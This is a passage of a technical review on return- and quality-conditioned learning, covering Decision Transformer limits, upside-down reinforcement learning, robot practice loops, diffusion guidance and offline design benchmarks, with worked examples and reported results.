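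*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) tested several methods trained on 1,000 such plays. Return conditioning and cloning of only the winning plays both favored neither machine, as calculated, while the paper's own method performed almost as well as possible. That method replaces the return with a learned code for each episode. A training constraint keeps the code from carrying any information about the next reward or state beyond what the history and the action already provide. The code can therefore record which machine the player chose, but not whether the play won. Another network estimates the average return for each code, and at run time the program samples many codes and uses the one with the highest estimate.

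"You Can't Count on Luck" proves that, with perfect training, the estimate for any code found in the data equals the average return the agent will get. The paper also notes that ESPER removes luck in which state comes next, but not luck in the reward itself. ESPER also gives two different behaviours the same label if they have the same average return, so the model may mix them.

The repair mattered more when the data was worse. In FrozenLake, a grid game where the agent often slips sideways, the Decision Transformer performed about as well as the repaired model when 30% of the data-collecting player's actions were random. At 70%, the Decision Transformer had little advantage over a plain clone, while the repaired model still did reasonably well. Yang and colleagues also cite earlier counterexamples showing that randomness can make upside-down reinforcement learning diverge.

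Luck affects labels for text too. Suppose we label scientific papers with their citation counts and ask a model for a paper with 5,000 citations. Some papers reach that number because they appeared just before their field became fashionable. If papers making bold claims on new topics occasionally get thousands of citations but usually get almost none, the model will tend to write those, even when careful work would earn more citations on average. We could instead label each paper with the average count for similar papers. But if "similar" is too broad, an exceptional paper gets the same label as the mediocre papers grouped with it, and the model cannot learn what made it exceptional.

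### Good combinations that no episode contains

Return conditioning can also fail when chance plays no part. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, show this with a task of two steps. We can think of it as going left or right twice, where right always pays 1 and left pays nothing. The data consist of two episodes, here with their returns-to-go as labels:

| Episode | Step 1 | Step 2 |
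|---|---|---|
| A | label 1, left | label 1, right |
| B | label 1, right | label 0, left |

Going right twice would earn 2. Episode B contains the first half of this route and episode A the second half, but neither has a return of 2. Both episodes are labelled 1 at the first step, so a network can't use the labels to tell which action is better there, and it has no trend to extrapolate from 1 to 2. Zhou and colleagues assume that a model given an unseen label behaves as it learned to behave in the same state under labels it has seen. Under this assumption, a model given a label of 2 goes right at the first step only half the time. A real network might respond differently, but nothing in its training would make it more likely to go right.

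Another of their proofs needs no such assumption, but it covers only models that see the current state and label without the earlier steps. In a different task, left earns a reward of 1 at the first step and right earns a reward of 1 at the second. One episode goes right twice and another goes left twice, so each earns 1. The training examples are the same as before: at step 1, a label of 1 with either action, and at step 2, a label of 1 with right and a label of 0 with left. Yet the best first move is now left. The examples don't show which task they came from, so a model trained on them will fall short of the best return by half a point or more on average in at least one of the two tasks. A larger network or more copies of the same episodes would not remove this shortfall.

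The Decision Transformer takes earlier steps as input, so this proof does not apply to it. But the history can make its performance worse, because the only episode that starts by going right then goes left.

Value-based methods solve the task by scoring each action separately:

value of an action = its reward + the highest value available at the next step

At the second step, right is worth 1 and left is worth 0. At the first step, right is worth 1 + 1 = 2 and left is worth 0 + 1 = 1, so the method goes right both times. Only episode B went right first, but the method can add the second step's value from episode A because both episodes pass through the same state.

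In the graph example from the previous section, Chen and colleagues achieved some stitching by predicting a new target at every step. That would help only partly here. For a model without memory, the target at the first step would be 1, the highest return in the data, and the model would go right half the time. At the second step the target would again be 1, and the model would go right. The total return would be 2 or 1, depending on the first move, for an average of 1.5.

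Changing the training labels also fixes the first move. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the Q-learning Decision Transformer, which uses a learned value as the label instead of the return-to-go. In the example, going right at the first step would get a label of 2 and going left a label of 1. A request for 2 would then lead the model to go right, if the value estimates are correct.

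Zhou and colleagues instead create the missing episodes. They train one network to predict the next state and reward, and another to imitate the actions in the data. They run the two together to simulate episodes and keep only those whose predicted return is higher than any in the original data. They then train a return-conditioned model on these episodes. In the two-step task, an imitator without memory would go right twice in about a quarter of the simulated episodes, and only those would pass the filter. The training data would then include a return of 2, so asking for it would no longer require label extrapolation.

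Filtering simulated episodes for high returns requires generating many more of them when tasks are long. If a task required 20 correct choices and the imitator got each one right with a probability of one half, only about one simulated episode in a million would be perfect. The filter can also keep episodes that look good only because the simulation is wrong.

Training on simulated episodes worked well in a maze designed to require stitching, which means combining parts of different episodes. Half of the episodes in the original data reached the goal by a long detour, and the other half followed the start of a direct route but stopped partway. These episodes averaged 40.7, and the best scored 71.8. Decision Transformer averaged 57.2, and a model that imitated the top 10% of episodes averaged 54.0. The model trained on simulated episodes averaged 91.5, with a standard deviation of 7.1 across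 four training runs, so its average score was higher than that of the best episode in the data. CQL, a value-based method, averaged only 34.8, so learning values did not guarantee success.

The next three tasks used a simulated robot arm. In one, the arm had to open a drawer and grasp the object inside. Each recorded episode attempted only one half of a task.

| Task | Trained on simulated episodes | Plain clone | CQL | Decision Transformer |
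|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object and place it in a tray | 48% | 7% | 22% | 0% |
| Open a drawer and take out the object | 51% | 38% | 11% | 0% |
| Close the drawer in the way, then open the target drawer and take out the object | 68% | 61% | 34% | 0% |

Many episodes had the maximum return of 1, but they began with the first half of the task already done. Decision Transformer and the clone therefore had no example of a full success from the task's starting position, yet the clone sometimes completed both halves. The clone also used a different type of network, so the absence of a return label may not explain its whole advantage. Simulated episodes helped only a little in the last task, and the simulation had to be accurate. When a simpler network predicted the robot's movements, success in the first task fell to zero.

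### Targets that are rare or missing

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a general guarantee for return conditioning under three conditions. Return coverage means that, from every starting state, at least a share α of the episodes in the data achieve the target return. Near-determinism means that each action has one expected result, which fails to occur with a probability of at most ε. Consistent conditioning means subtracting each reward from the label, as the Decision Transformer does. If an episode has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and the model fits unlimited data perfectly, then

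target return − average return achieved ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

If the environment is deterministic, ε is zero and the model achieves its target, however rare the target is. With even a little randomness, the guarantee depends heavily on how rare the target is. In a ten-step task where one action in 10,000 has an unexpected result, the model falls short by at most 0.12 if a tenth of the episodes reach the target. If only one in 1,000 reaches it, the bound rises to about 10, the highest possible return, so it guarantees nothing. If the target never occurs, α is zero and the theorem gives no bound.

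Each of the earlier failures violates one of these conditions. The gamble is far from deterministic, and a return of 2 in the left–right task has no coverage. The bound describes the worst case, so a model can do better, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues show with examples that no general bound could be much tighter.

Limited data makes rare targets even harder. In the paper's bound for finite data, the error from limited data is proportional to 1/α and shrinks with the fourth root of the number of episodes. If a target becomes ten times rarer, it therefore takes 10,000 times as many episodes to keep that part of the bound the same. It is unclear whether the true requirement is always that steep.

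Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a deterministic task that amounts to a choice between two rooms. In the better room, the right action gives a reward of 1, but the player who produced the data takes it only one time in ten. In the other room, the right action gives 0.5, and the player takes it half the time. A return of 3 requires three right actions in a row in the better room, which has a chance of 1 in 1,000, or six in the other, which has a chance of 1 in 64. Asking for a return of 3 therefore mostly leads to the worse room.

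The model would favor the better room only if asked for a return too high for the worse room to produce. If the task has 20 steps, that means a return above 10, which occurs at most once in ten billion episodes. More data would eventually fix this failure, but no one could collect enough. A value-based method needs far less data because it can learn the reward for the right action from individual steps and add up the rewards itself.

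An experiment with a simulated object moving on a plane shows the same effect in neural networks. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained models on 100 random walks of 400 steps and changed only the reward. When the reward rose gradually towards a goal area, return-conditioned models did well, though not as well as the best value-based method. When only the goal area gave a reward, they did poorly. When a ring around the goal also gave a penalty, they never learned to get a positive return, because a random walk that reached the goal usually spent more time in the ring than in the goal.

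Where good episodes are available, return conditioning can work better than the alternatives. On a robot-hand task with only 25 human demonstrations, it outperformed value-based methods, which recovered when the data grew to 5,000 expert episodes. Zhou and colleagues found a similar advantage in their maze when the data included complete runs along the direct route. The best of these runs scored 137.9. Simple return-conditioned networks averaged between 89.6 and 113, depending on their size, while CQL averaged between 11.5 and 37.8. Making the return-conditioned network 16 times wider raised its average only from 89.6 to 105, well short of the best run.

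The theorem does not rule out that a network might generalise to a target return that no episode achieved. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with two sets of episodes, one moving up from the start and the other travelling from the left side to the goal. A simple return-conditioned network without memory reached the goal almost as reliably as the value-based methods. It followed the usual path from the start until it reached a place where other episodes led to the goal, so the high label does not seem to have been the reason for its success. Decision Transformer failed because its memory kept it on the upward path. When the researchers added episodes that went right from the start, the simple network failed too.

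## Upside-down reinforcement learning and training in rounds

Most of the return-conditioned models in the last two sections learned from episodes recorded in advance, so the best example in their data never changed. Upside-down reinforcement learning, which appeared two years before the Decision Transformer, lets the agent add to its data. The agent starts with poor episodes, tries to follow a command for a high return, and trains on the resulting episodes. If a new episode has a higher return than all earlier ones, it becomes the best example for the next round.

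### Turning past episodes into commands

Conventional reinforcement learning predicts the reward an action will bring. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) makes the reward an input instead. The agent receives a command such as "get this much reward within this much time" and outputs an action. To create training examples, the program labels each stretch of a past episode with what the agent achieved there. If the agent collected 12 points between steps 40 and 90, its action at step 40 becomes an example of how to earn 12 points in 50 steps, even if the command at the time was to earn 30. An episode of 1,000 steps contains about half a million such stretches.

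Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, developed this into a working algorithm. When there are few states and actions, the agent can choose by counting:

probability of an action = matching stretches that begin with it / all matching stretches

A stretch matches if it starts in the current state and has the requested return and length. In their example, the first action earns 2 points and leads to a second state, where the only move loses 1 point. The second action earns 1 point and ends the episode. The second action therefore fits a command for 1 point in one step, while the first fits a command for 1 point in two steps.

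Counting fails if no stretch matches the command, so in practice a neural network learns the relationship and generalises from it. The networks easily learned to ignore the command when it was just another input alongside the state. Srivastava and colleagues got more reliable results by letting the command change the weights the network uses to process the state.

### Asking for roughly the best return so far

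Training starts with 30 or 50 episodes of random actions. The program trains the network on them, gives it new commands, adds the resulting episodes to the data, and repeats. It keeps only the best 50 to 600 episodes, depending on the task, so in later rounds the network trains mostly on good play.

Schmidhuber suggested that the agent could ask for twice the highest return so far. Srivastava and colleagues used smaller requests. They took a number of the best episodes, calculated the mean M and standard deviation S of their returns, and requested a random return between M and M + S. If the five best episodes scored 180, 190, 200, 210 and 220, M is 200 and S is about 14, so the requests lie between 200 and about 214, below the best return of 220. M + S can exceed the best return only when the returns are lopsided, with most close to the top and a few far below.

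In Swimmer, where a jointed robot learns to move through a fluid, the best settings that Srivastava and colleagues found used only the best episode to set the command. The standard deviation of one number is zero, so every attempt began with a request for exactly the best return so far, never a higher one. The agent still progressed from random movements to outperforming two of three conventional methods and matching the third. Its attempts varied, and any that happened to beat the request raised the next request. This is good evidence that the loop can improve without label extrapolation.

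The results on the other tasks were mixed. Each method had 20 training runs per task. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, upside-down reinforcement learning passed an average return of 200, which counts as solving the task, but one of the two conventional methods did better. In TakeCover, a game about dodging fireballs, upside-down reinforcement learning clearly beat both. On a double-pendulum balancing task, most of its runs reached the maximum return of about 9,300, but they took longer than the conventional methods, and some runs had not reached it after 5 million steps.

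The LunarLander agent began with 50 random flights. Srivastava and colleagues do not list the scores of those flights, but a random pilot almost always crashes, so the agent's average above 200 is very probably better than the best of them. Random flights are easy to beat, however, so this result tells us little about surpassing skilled players.

After training, one LunarLander agent's returns closely followed the requested returns, with a correlation of about 0.98. On a version of the task that gives all its reward at the end, one agent followed the requested returns, while another that differed only in its random seed scored above 200 for almost any request. Evidently an agent can learn to play well in this loop without learning what most of the labels mean, since training on the best episodes already pushes it towards good play.

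### How relabelling can make a good agent worse

In environments with randomness, the loop may never reach the best behaviour. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, for a simplified version in which each command names a goal to reach. "Diverge" means that the agent fails to approach the best behaviour and may even get worse.

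Their example amounts to two buttons and two rooms. Each button takes the agent to its own room 60% of the time and to the other room 40% of the time. The best an agent can do is press the button for the requested room, which succeeds 60% of the time. Suppose the agent already does this, and we collect 500 episodes for each request:

| Requested room | Button pressed | Ended in left room | Ended in right room |
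|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 300 | 200 |
| Right | Right | 200 | 300 |

The program now relabels every episode with the room the agent reached. Of the 500 examples of reaching the left room, 300 used the left button and 200 used the right. So when we ask the retrained agent for the left room, it presses the left button only 60% of the time, and its success rate falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Further rounds leave it at 52%, no matter how much data we collect. An agent that starts by pressing buttons at random also ends up at 52%.

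The problem is that relabelling turns accidental arrivals into demonstrations. We could instead keep only the episodes that ended in the requested room. The good agent would then stay at 60%, because all its remaining examples use the right button for the request. An agent that starts at random would improve, because each round would multiply its odds of pressing the correct button by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Its probability of pressing it would rise from 50% to 60%, 69%, 77% and eventually close to 100%. The drawback is that this method discards the failures, which relabelling was meant to use.

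If the buttons always work, relabelling does no harm. Štrupl and colleagues note that Schmidhuber had reserved this version of the loop for deterministic environments. Their proof also doesn't account for favouring the best episodes, as Srivastava and colleagues' agents did. Favouring them doesn't solve the problem in general, because the highest returns may come from lucky gambles. It is still unclear when the method is useful despite falling short of the optimum.

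### What the environment adds

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* proposes a similar loop for models that start by imitating people. Once the model performs competently, it acts in the environment and also trains on its own episodes. A commenter on the essay objected that all the improvement must come from the environment, because training on the model's own samples would change nothing on average if the model also made up the situations and rewards. The author agreed that the loop needs real outcomes.

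The objection follows from a short calculation. A training step on a sample x moves the model's parameters in the direction that increases log p(x). If the model draws the samples itself, the average step is

Σx p(x) × slope of log p(x) = Σx p(x) × (slope of p(x)) / p(x) = slope of Σx p(x) = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to one. Suppose a model writes a cliché 70% of the time and an original line 30% of the time. Its samples contain more clichés, but each original line has a stronger effect on the probabilities, by a ratio of 1/0.3 to 1/0.7, so on average the two effects cancel exactly.

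They may not cancel out in a given round. An output with a probability of 1% is missing from 100 samples about 37% of the time. If the next model fits those samples perfectly, it can never produce that output again. Training without scores therefore tends to lose rare outputs over time, including the good ones. The calculation also assumes a temperature of 1. Retraining on samples from a lower temperature changes the model, but only by favouring outputs that were already common, as the vote did in the chess experiments.

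Scoring breaks the balance. Suppose the program keeps output x with probability k(x) and retrains on what it keeps. If r(x) is the quality of x, the model's average quality changes by

covariance of k and r / average of k

The covariance is positive if the program keeps better outputs more often, and zero if it keeps outputs regardless of their quality. If it keeps every original line but only half the clichés, the share of original lines rises from 30% to 46%. The information about which lines to keep was not in the model's own samples, but it can come from a game score or a human marker. If the scores are wrong, the loop will raise the average score whether or not the outputs improve.

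Another commenter distinguished two benefits of acting in the environment. The model learns which behaviours it can't carry out and stops attempting them. It also makes small random changes, some of which turn out to be improvements, and only these changes can produce a new best example.

For example, suppose a task has 20 separate choices and the starting players get each one right half the time. The best of 100 episodes will usually have 15 or 16 right choices, and the best ten will average just under 14. A model that imitates those ten episodes one choice at a time will get about 69% of its choices right. The best of its own 100 episodes will usually have 18 or 19 right, more than any episode in the starting data. The environment scores these attempts, and the best ten become the examples for the next round. Each new record combines choices the players had already made, so the loop does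 a kind of stitching, and it never requires a label above the best in the data.

If none of the starting players ever makes the right choice at one of the 20 points, the model cannot learn that choice by imitation, and its best score stays at 19. To score 20, the model has to make the right choice by accident, so Schmidhuber's version of the loop changes some actions at random.

How quickly a new discovery spreads depends on what return the model is asked for. The essay favours asking for a return in the top 5% of past episodes, a target that rises as the data improve. If one of 10,000 episodes contains a far better strategy, it is one of 500 in the top 5%, and a model that imitates those 500 will rarely use it. The essay argues that new behaviour, including undesirable behaviour, would therefore spread slowly enough for people to notice. But if the strategy works every time, it will appear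 in about 20 of the next 10,000 episodes, then about 400, then about 8,000, so the delay is only a few rounds. One commenter doubted there would be even that much delay, because a network that understands its environment might change its behaviour after a single example.

### A robot that practises

Training in rounds has since moved from simulations to real robots. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that controls a pair of robot arms using camera images and a written instruction. Its quality label is the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether an action turned out better than expected.

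A second network supplies the expectation. It learns to estimate V, which is minus the number of steps left until the robot completes the task, with a very low value if the attempt is going to fail. Every step has a reward of −1, and the advantage of an action is

advantage = reward over the next N steps + V after those steps − V before them

Suppose the network predicts that the robot needs 600 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 500. The advantage is −50 − 500 + 600 = 50, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot instead drops something and the estimate rises to 900 steps, the advantage is −350. The label is positive if the advantage exceeds a threshold set for each task.

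This label avoids several problems with returns. Each action gets its own label, so a skilful movement counts as positive even if the attempt later fails. At run time the request is always "positive", a label that is common in the data, but the standard for it rises as the robot improves, because the second network retrains on the new attempts and its predictions rise. Luck causes fewer errors because V averages over what usually happens next, although a lucky result within the N steps still counts in the action's favour.

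The model first trains on tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations of many tasks, and then on demonstrations of one task. The robot attempts that task, people record whether it succeeded, and sometimes an operator takes over to correct a mistake. These corrections always get a positive label. Both networks then retrain on all the data for the task, starting each time from their general pretrained versions. Amin and colleagues found this useful for preventing drift over several rounds.

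Practice had the largest effect on folding varied laundry and making espresso. Successful completions per hour more than doubled on these tasks, and the failure rate fell by roughly half. The robot probably also worked faster, because halving the failure rate doubles the number of successes only if two thirds of the attempts had originally failed. In one demonstration, the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours.

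The robot did not achieve this entirely on its own, because the training included the operators' corrections. Amin and colleagues say that corrections mainly fix large mistakes and do little for overall speed, which suggests the advantage labels contributed to the faster work. The figures compare the robot with its own earlier versions, so they show that it improved on what it had learned from demonstrations, but not that it beat the best demonstration.

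Others have adopted the method. *ExToken* (2026), a paper on how such robot models explore, describes it as an approximate improvement that developers can repeat whenever they collect new experience.

### Amplifying the effect of a label

If a label improves a model's output, exaggerating the label's effect may improve it further. A technique called guidance, which also has uses in designing molecules, does this without changing the label. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, applied it to choosing actions. The program compares the probability of an action a with and without the label "good", and raises the ratio to a power w, the guidance weight:

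guided probability ∝ p(a) × [p(a | good) / p(a)]^w

A weight of 0 ignores the label, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary conditioning. Suppose a model chooses action A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and the label changes these to 0.4 and 0.6. At a weight of 2, A gets 0.7 × (0.4/0.7)², or about 0.23, and B gets 0.3 × (0.6/0.3)², or 1.2. Rescaled to add up to one, these become about 0.16 and 0.84:

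| Guidance weight | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 16% | 84% |
| 3 | 5% | 95% |

By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is proportional to the chance that the action earns the label. In the button example, where each round of keeping only the successes multiplied the odds by 1.5, a weight of 2 therefore has the same effect as two rounds. But a second round tests the new behaviour in the environment, while guidance uses the same estimate twice.

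For robot movements, the model is usually a diffusion model or a close relative, which starts from random noise and refines it into an action in small steps. At each step, the program pushes the action further in the direction associated with the label. This can take the action beyond what the model would normally produce with or without the label. If the unlabelled actions follow a bell curve around 0 and the labelled ones a bell curve around 1, both with a standard deviation of 1, a weight of 3 produces actions centred on 3. Only about one in 740 unlabelled actions and one in 44 labelled actions lies above that point. Guidance can therefore extrapolate even when the label comes from within the data, but this helps only if actions keep getting better in that direction.

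Frans and colleagues prove that the guided model is at least as good as the unlabelled one at any weight, if an action with a higher advantage is never less likely to earn the label. Like the earlier calculation for retraining on scored outputs, the proof uses a covariance, which can't be negative when both quantities rise together. It assumes that the advantages are correct and that actions are sampled exactly from the guided probabilities. It doesn't guarantee that a higher weight is better than a lower one over a whole task, because the advantages are calculated for the old behaviour.

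In the clearest experiment, Frans and colleagues compared ordinary conditioning with a weight of 3 on 24 simulated tasks. The label was a goal that the agent had to reach. The higher weight raised the average success rate on 17 tasks, lowered it on three, and left it unchanged on four. Success rose from 4% to 30% in the largest maze for a simple moving point, and from 13% to 37% in a task where the agent handled a cube using camera images. In a maze with teleporters, it fell from 46% to 41%. Some of the smaller differences are within the variation between training runs, but the pattern across tasks favours amplification.

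In theory, amplification has no effect when every action either certainly earns the label or certainly doesn't, because the probabilities are then one and zero, and raising them to a higher power leaves them unchanged. In tests with this type of label, however, Frans and colleagues found that a higher weight could still improve performance. Real networks learn the effect of the label imperfectly, so ordinary conditioning may leave some bad actions for guidance to remove.

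On some tasks, raising the weight beyond a certain point reduced performance, probably because the actions had moved too far from the data. Amin and colleagues warn that high weights can push a robot's actions to the limits of their range and make its behaviour aggressive. They found it easier to get good results by choosing a suitable threshold for a positive label and leaving the weight at 1. No weight can correct a misleading label, because guidance also amplifies the errors in the model's estimates.

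New attempts can catch such errors. *ReGuide* (2026) guides a diffusion model while the robot acts, then updates the model on the resulting data. The next round of guidance starts from the updated model, so it can go beyond the first round without a higher guidance weight.

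## Designing molecules and machines with scores above the best known

Unlike the robot in the previous section, which could practise and collect new scores, engineers and chemists often have only a list of past designs with measured scores, because building and testing a new design is expensive. They want a design that scores higher than anything on the list, which makes this the most direct test of label extrapolation. Researchers train a model on the scored designs, ask it for a design with a higher score, and then score what it proposes. The review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025) describes two approaches. One learns to predict a design's score and then adjusts designs to raise the prediction. The other, quality conditioning, generates designs for a requested score.

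### A benchmark that withholds its best designs

*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) contains eight such problems, five of which matter here. Two involve finding a DNA sequence of eight or ten letters that binds strongly to a particular protein. Another involves finding the chemical formula of a superconductor that works at a high temperature. The other two involve designing the body shape of a simulated four-legged robot, called Ant or D'Kitty, by choosing the size, angle and position of its limbs.

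The training data leave out the best known designs. For eight-letter DNA, biologists had measured every possible sequence, and the models train only on the lower-scoring half. For superconductors, they train on the lower 80% of 21,263 materials, the best of which works at up to 74 kelvin, compared with 185 for the best in the full collection. For the robots, the paper says the top 40% were removed. However, *Diffusion Models for Black-Box Optimization* (Krishnamoorthy, Mashkaria and Grover, 2023) lists 10,004 training designs out of 25,009, so the models probably train on only the lowest 40%.

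To make tasks comparable, Trabucco and colleagues rescale every score:

normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The lowest and highest values come from the full collection, including the withheld designs, so a score of 1 matches the best known design. The best superconductor in the training data scores 74/185, or 0.40. Knowing the best training score avoids the uncertainty about the Seaquest result.

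The program scores each proposed DNA sequence by looking up its measured binding strength, and each proposed robot by running a simulation. Nobody can synthesise thousands of superconductors for a benchmark, so the program estimates their critical temperatures with a random forest, a standard prediction method, trained on the full collection.

Trabucco and colleagues explain how a proposed design could outscore every training design without new measurements. Suppose a design's score is the sum of contributions from separate parts. If one robot has the best front legs and another has the best back legs, a model that has learned this structure can combine them, which is another case of stitching. In their toy example, the score is −x² − y². The designs (0, 3) and (3, 0) both score −9, but taking x from the first and y from the second gives (0, 0), which scores 0.

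### How two models choose what to ask for

Like value-based methods, a search for the design with the highest predicted score tends to pick one whose score the predictor overestimates, particularly one unlike anything in its training data. Kumar and Levine (2019), in *Model Inversion Networks for Model-Based Optimization*, therefore train a network to go from scores to designs instead. Their model, MIN, takes a requested score y and random numbers z and produces a design g(y, z). Varying z produces different designs for the same score. During training, a second network is trained to distinguish generated designs from real ones with that score, and the first is trained to produce designs that the second classifies as real.

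To choose the target, Kumar and Levine also train an ordinary predictor f, which estimates a design's score. The program then searches for the y and z that make

f(g(y, z)) as high as possible, while |y − f(g(y, z))| ≤ ε and z is not too unusual

Suppose we ask the generator for a superconductor that works at 80 kelvin, and the predictor estimates 79 for the resulting formula. The two numbers are close, so 80 is an acceptable target. If we ask for 120 and the predictor estimates 85, the target is probably too high. We can therefore set a target above the best training score, but only if the predictor's estimate is close to that target. This check isn't fully independent, because both networks learned from the same designs and may make the same mistake.

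Krishnamoorthy and colleagues use a diffusion model, which they call DDOM, and give it the score as an extra input. To focus on good designs without discarding the rest, they sort the training data into bins by score and give each bin the weight

n / (n + K) × e^(−(best score − bin's score) / τ)

Here n is the number of designs in the bin, and K and τ are settings. The first factor keeps a bin with very few designs from dominating, and the second favours high scores.

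DDOM always conditions on the highest score in the training data, so where it surpasses that data, a label above the data's range is not the cause. It amplifies the label's effect through guidance, at a strength equivalent to a weight of 3 in the previous section's formula. Without this amplification, it performed very poorly on superconductors.

### The best of a batch and the typical proposal

Papers on these tasks usually report only the best score among 128 or 256 proposals. The table also gives the median score for batches of 128. The best scores come from Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, the medians for MIN from Trabucco and colleagues, and the medians for DDOM from *ROOT* (2025), which covers four of the five tasks.

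| Task | Best training design | MIN, best of 256 | MIN, median | DDOM, best of 256 | DDOM, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.938 | 0.421 | 0.971 | 0.404 |
| DNA, 10 letters | 0.467 | 0.659 | 0.468 | 0.688 | 0.456 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.484 | 0.336 | 0.560 | – |
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.942 | 0.618 | 0.957 | 0.568 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.944 | 0.887 | 0.926 | 0.814 |

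(For three of the tasks, the best scores that Trabucco and colleagues print for MIN are identical to another method's, apparently by mistake, so the table does not use them.)

The best proposal beats the best training design in every row, but the typical proposal is usually about as good as that design or worse. The number of attempts explains some of this difference. If the scores in a batch follow a bell curve, the best of 256 will be about 2.8 standard deviations above the average. Finding that best proposal also requires scoring the whole batch, which in a real project would mean 256 new experiments. CMA-ES, a conventional search method, is an extreme case. In Trabucco and colleagues' tests on Ant, its best proposal averaged 1.214, above every known design, while its median was −0.045, below the worst known design.

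In the eight-letter DNA task, a high best score can mean little, because random guessing can also produce one. The models learn from the weaker half of all possible sequences, so every sequence in the other half is at least as good as the best training example. Ten sequences picked at random would have a 99.9% chance of including one from the better half, and the best of 256 would typically rank in the top 0.4% of all sequences. Neither model's typical proposal is as good as a typical random sequence, which scores about 0.44. DDOM's result is roughly what Bayes' rule predicts, since the model was conditioned on a score of 0.439 and its designs mostly score slightly less.

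The robot tasks are harder to beat by luck, because random body shapes usually perform badly. On Ant, the median MIN proposal scored 0.618, clearly above the best training design at 0.565, and *ROOT* reports the same median. This is good evidence that MIN can surpass the best example without relying on a lucky proposal, but conditioning on a higher label may not be the cause. The robot designs came from adding random changes to a standard body and then running a search for improvements. If many of those changes were harmful, a model could do better by averaging them out, which would be denoising. Researchers could test this by fixing MIN's target at the best training score and seeing whether the median falls.

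DDOM's median score on Ant is less certain. *ROOT* reports 0.568, but *Training Diffusion Language Models for Black-Box Optimization* (2026) reports 0.323, far below the score of the best training design.

An alternative to quality conditioning is gradient ascent on a learned predictor of the score. When Trabucco and colleagues tried this, the median proposal scored 0.609 on eight-letter DNA and 0.476 on superconductors, both above the best training design. The method did badly on Ant, where the median was only 0.134. The DNA result may depend on the implementation. A version that averages several predictors had a median of 0.616 on that task in *Design-Bench* but only 0.441 in *Training Diffusion Language Models for Black-Box Optimization*.

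*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) compares 25 methods and finds that its own method beats the best training design on all five tasks. The comparison again counts only the best proposal in each batch.

Kumar and Levine report one experiment outside this benchmark in which even the average output may have beaten the best example. They trained MIN on photographs of faces and asked for the youngest face possible. When everyone in the data was at least 15, the generated faces had an average apparent age of 13.6. When everyone was at least 25, the average was 26.2, so the average output no longer beat the best example, although the youngest generated face appeared to be 23.9. Thirteen people judged the ages of the generated faces by making comparisons, while the real faces had recorded ages. The 1.4-year difference in the first case could easily arise if people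 tend to underestimate the age of 15-year-olds.

### Raising the label past the best score

Krishnamoorthy and colleagues tested whether requesting a higher score helps. They used the Branin function, a standard test problem that assigns a score to every point in a rectangle and has three equally high peaks. They trained DDOM on points spread evenly over the rectangle, after removing the top 10% by score. They then examined 256 proposals for each of several requested scores.

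Some proposals scored higher than any remaining training point. But the average and best scores were both highest when the label was about equal to the best score in the data, rather than higher. The model could still exceed its data partly because the surface was smooth. On a smooth surface, the missing points form small regions around the peaks, surrounded by points that score slightly less, so a proposal aimed at the edge of a region will often land inside it if it misses a little. In a space with dozens of dimensions and abrupt changes in score, small misses are less likely to be improvements. Trabucco and colleagues show, for example, that slightly changing the angle of one of D'Kitty's legs can greatly reduce its score.

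On superconductors, DDOM's average score followed the requested score up to about the best in the training data and then levelled off. The paper still describes a fairly high correlation at very large requested scores, so requesting scores that high did not ruin the results.

Two further experiments on superconductors show how easily the best of a batch can beat the training data, where the best material scored 74 kelvin. With accurate labels, the best of DDOM's proposals averaged 103.6 kelvin. It still averaged 79.4 when Krishnamoorthy and colleagues added label noise as large as the best training score, and 83.1 when they removed 99% of the training data, leaving about 170 materials. Beating 74 is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to use its labels. The drop from 103.6 to 79.4 is better evidence, because it shows that much of the gain came from accurate labels.

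### The cost of leaving the data

In *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied when a higher target score should help in theory. They start with a small set of scored designs and a much larger set without scores. They train a predictor on the scored designs and use it to score the rest. They then train a diffusion model on the newly scored designs, and the user asks it for designs with a target score *a*.

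The proof relies on strong assumptions. Each design consists of D numbers but really depends on only d hidden ones, so all valid designs lie on a flat surface within a larger space. The hidden numbers follow a bell curve. Along the surface, the score rises in a straight line in one direction, and a design that leaves the surface incurs a penalty. The penalty represents, for example, a protein that no longer folds. (The paper adds this term to the score instead of subtracting it, but the explanation and the result treat it as a penalty.)

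Under these assumptions,

a − average score achieved ≤ prediction error + generation error + penalty for leaving the surface

The prediction error comes from learning the scores from limited data. It grows with the target and shrinks as the number of scored designs increases. The generation error arises because the diffusion model doesn't reproduce the intended distribution exactly. If the spread of the hidden numbers is known, this error is at most proportional to

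a × max(a, d) / n^(1/6)

where n is the number of unscored designs. Halving it takes 64 times as many designs. While the target is below d, the error grows in proportion to the target, but above d it grows with its square.

If we ignore the other two terms and assume that d is 16 and the generation error is 0.02 × a × max(a, 16), a target of 10 guarantees an average score of 6.8, and a target of 25 guarantees 12.5. At 40 the guarantee falls to 8, and at 50 it is zero. Raising the target increases the guarantee until the error starts to rise faster than the target. The real scores could be higher than these guarantees.

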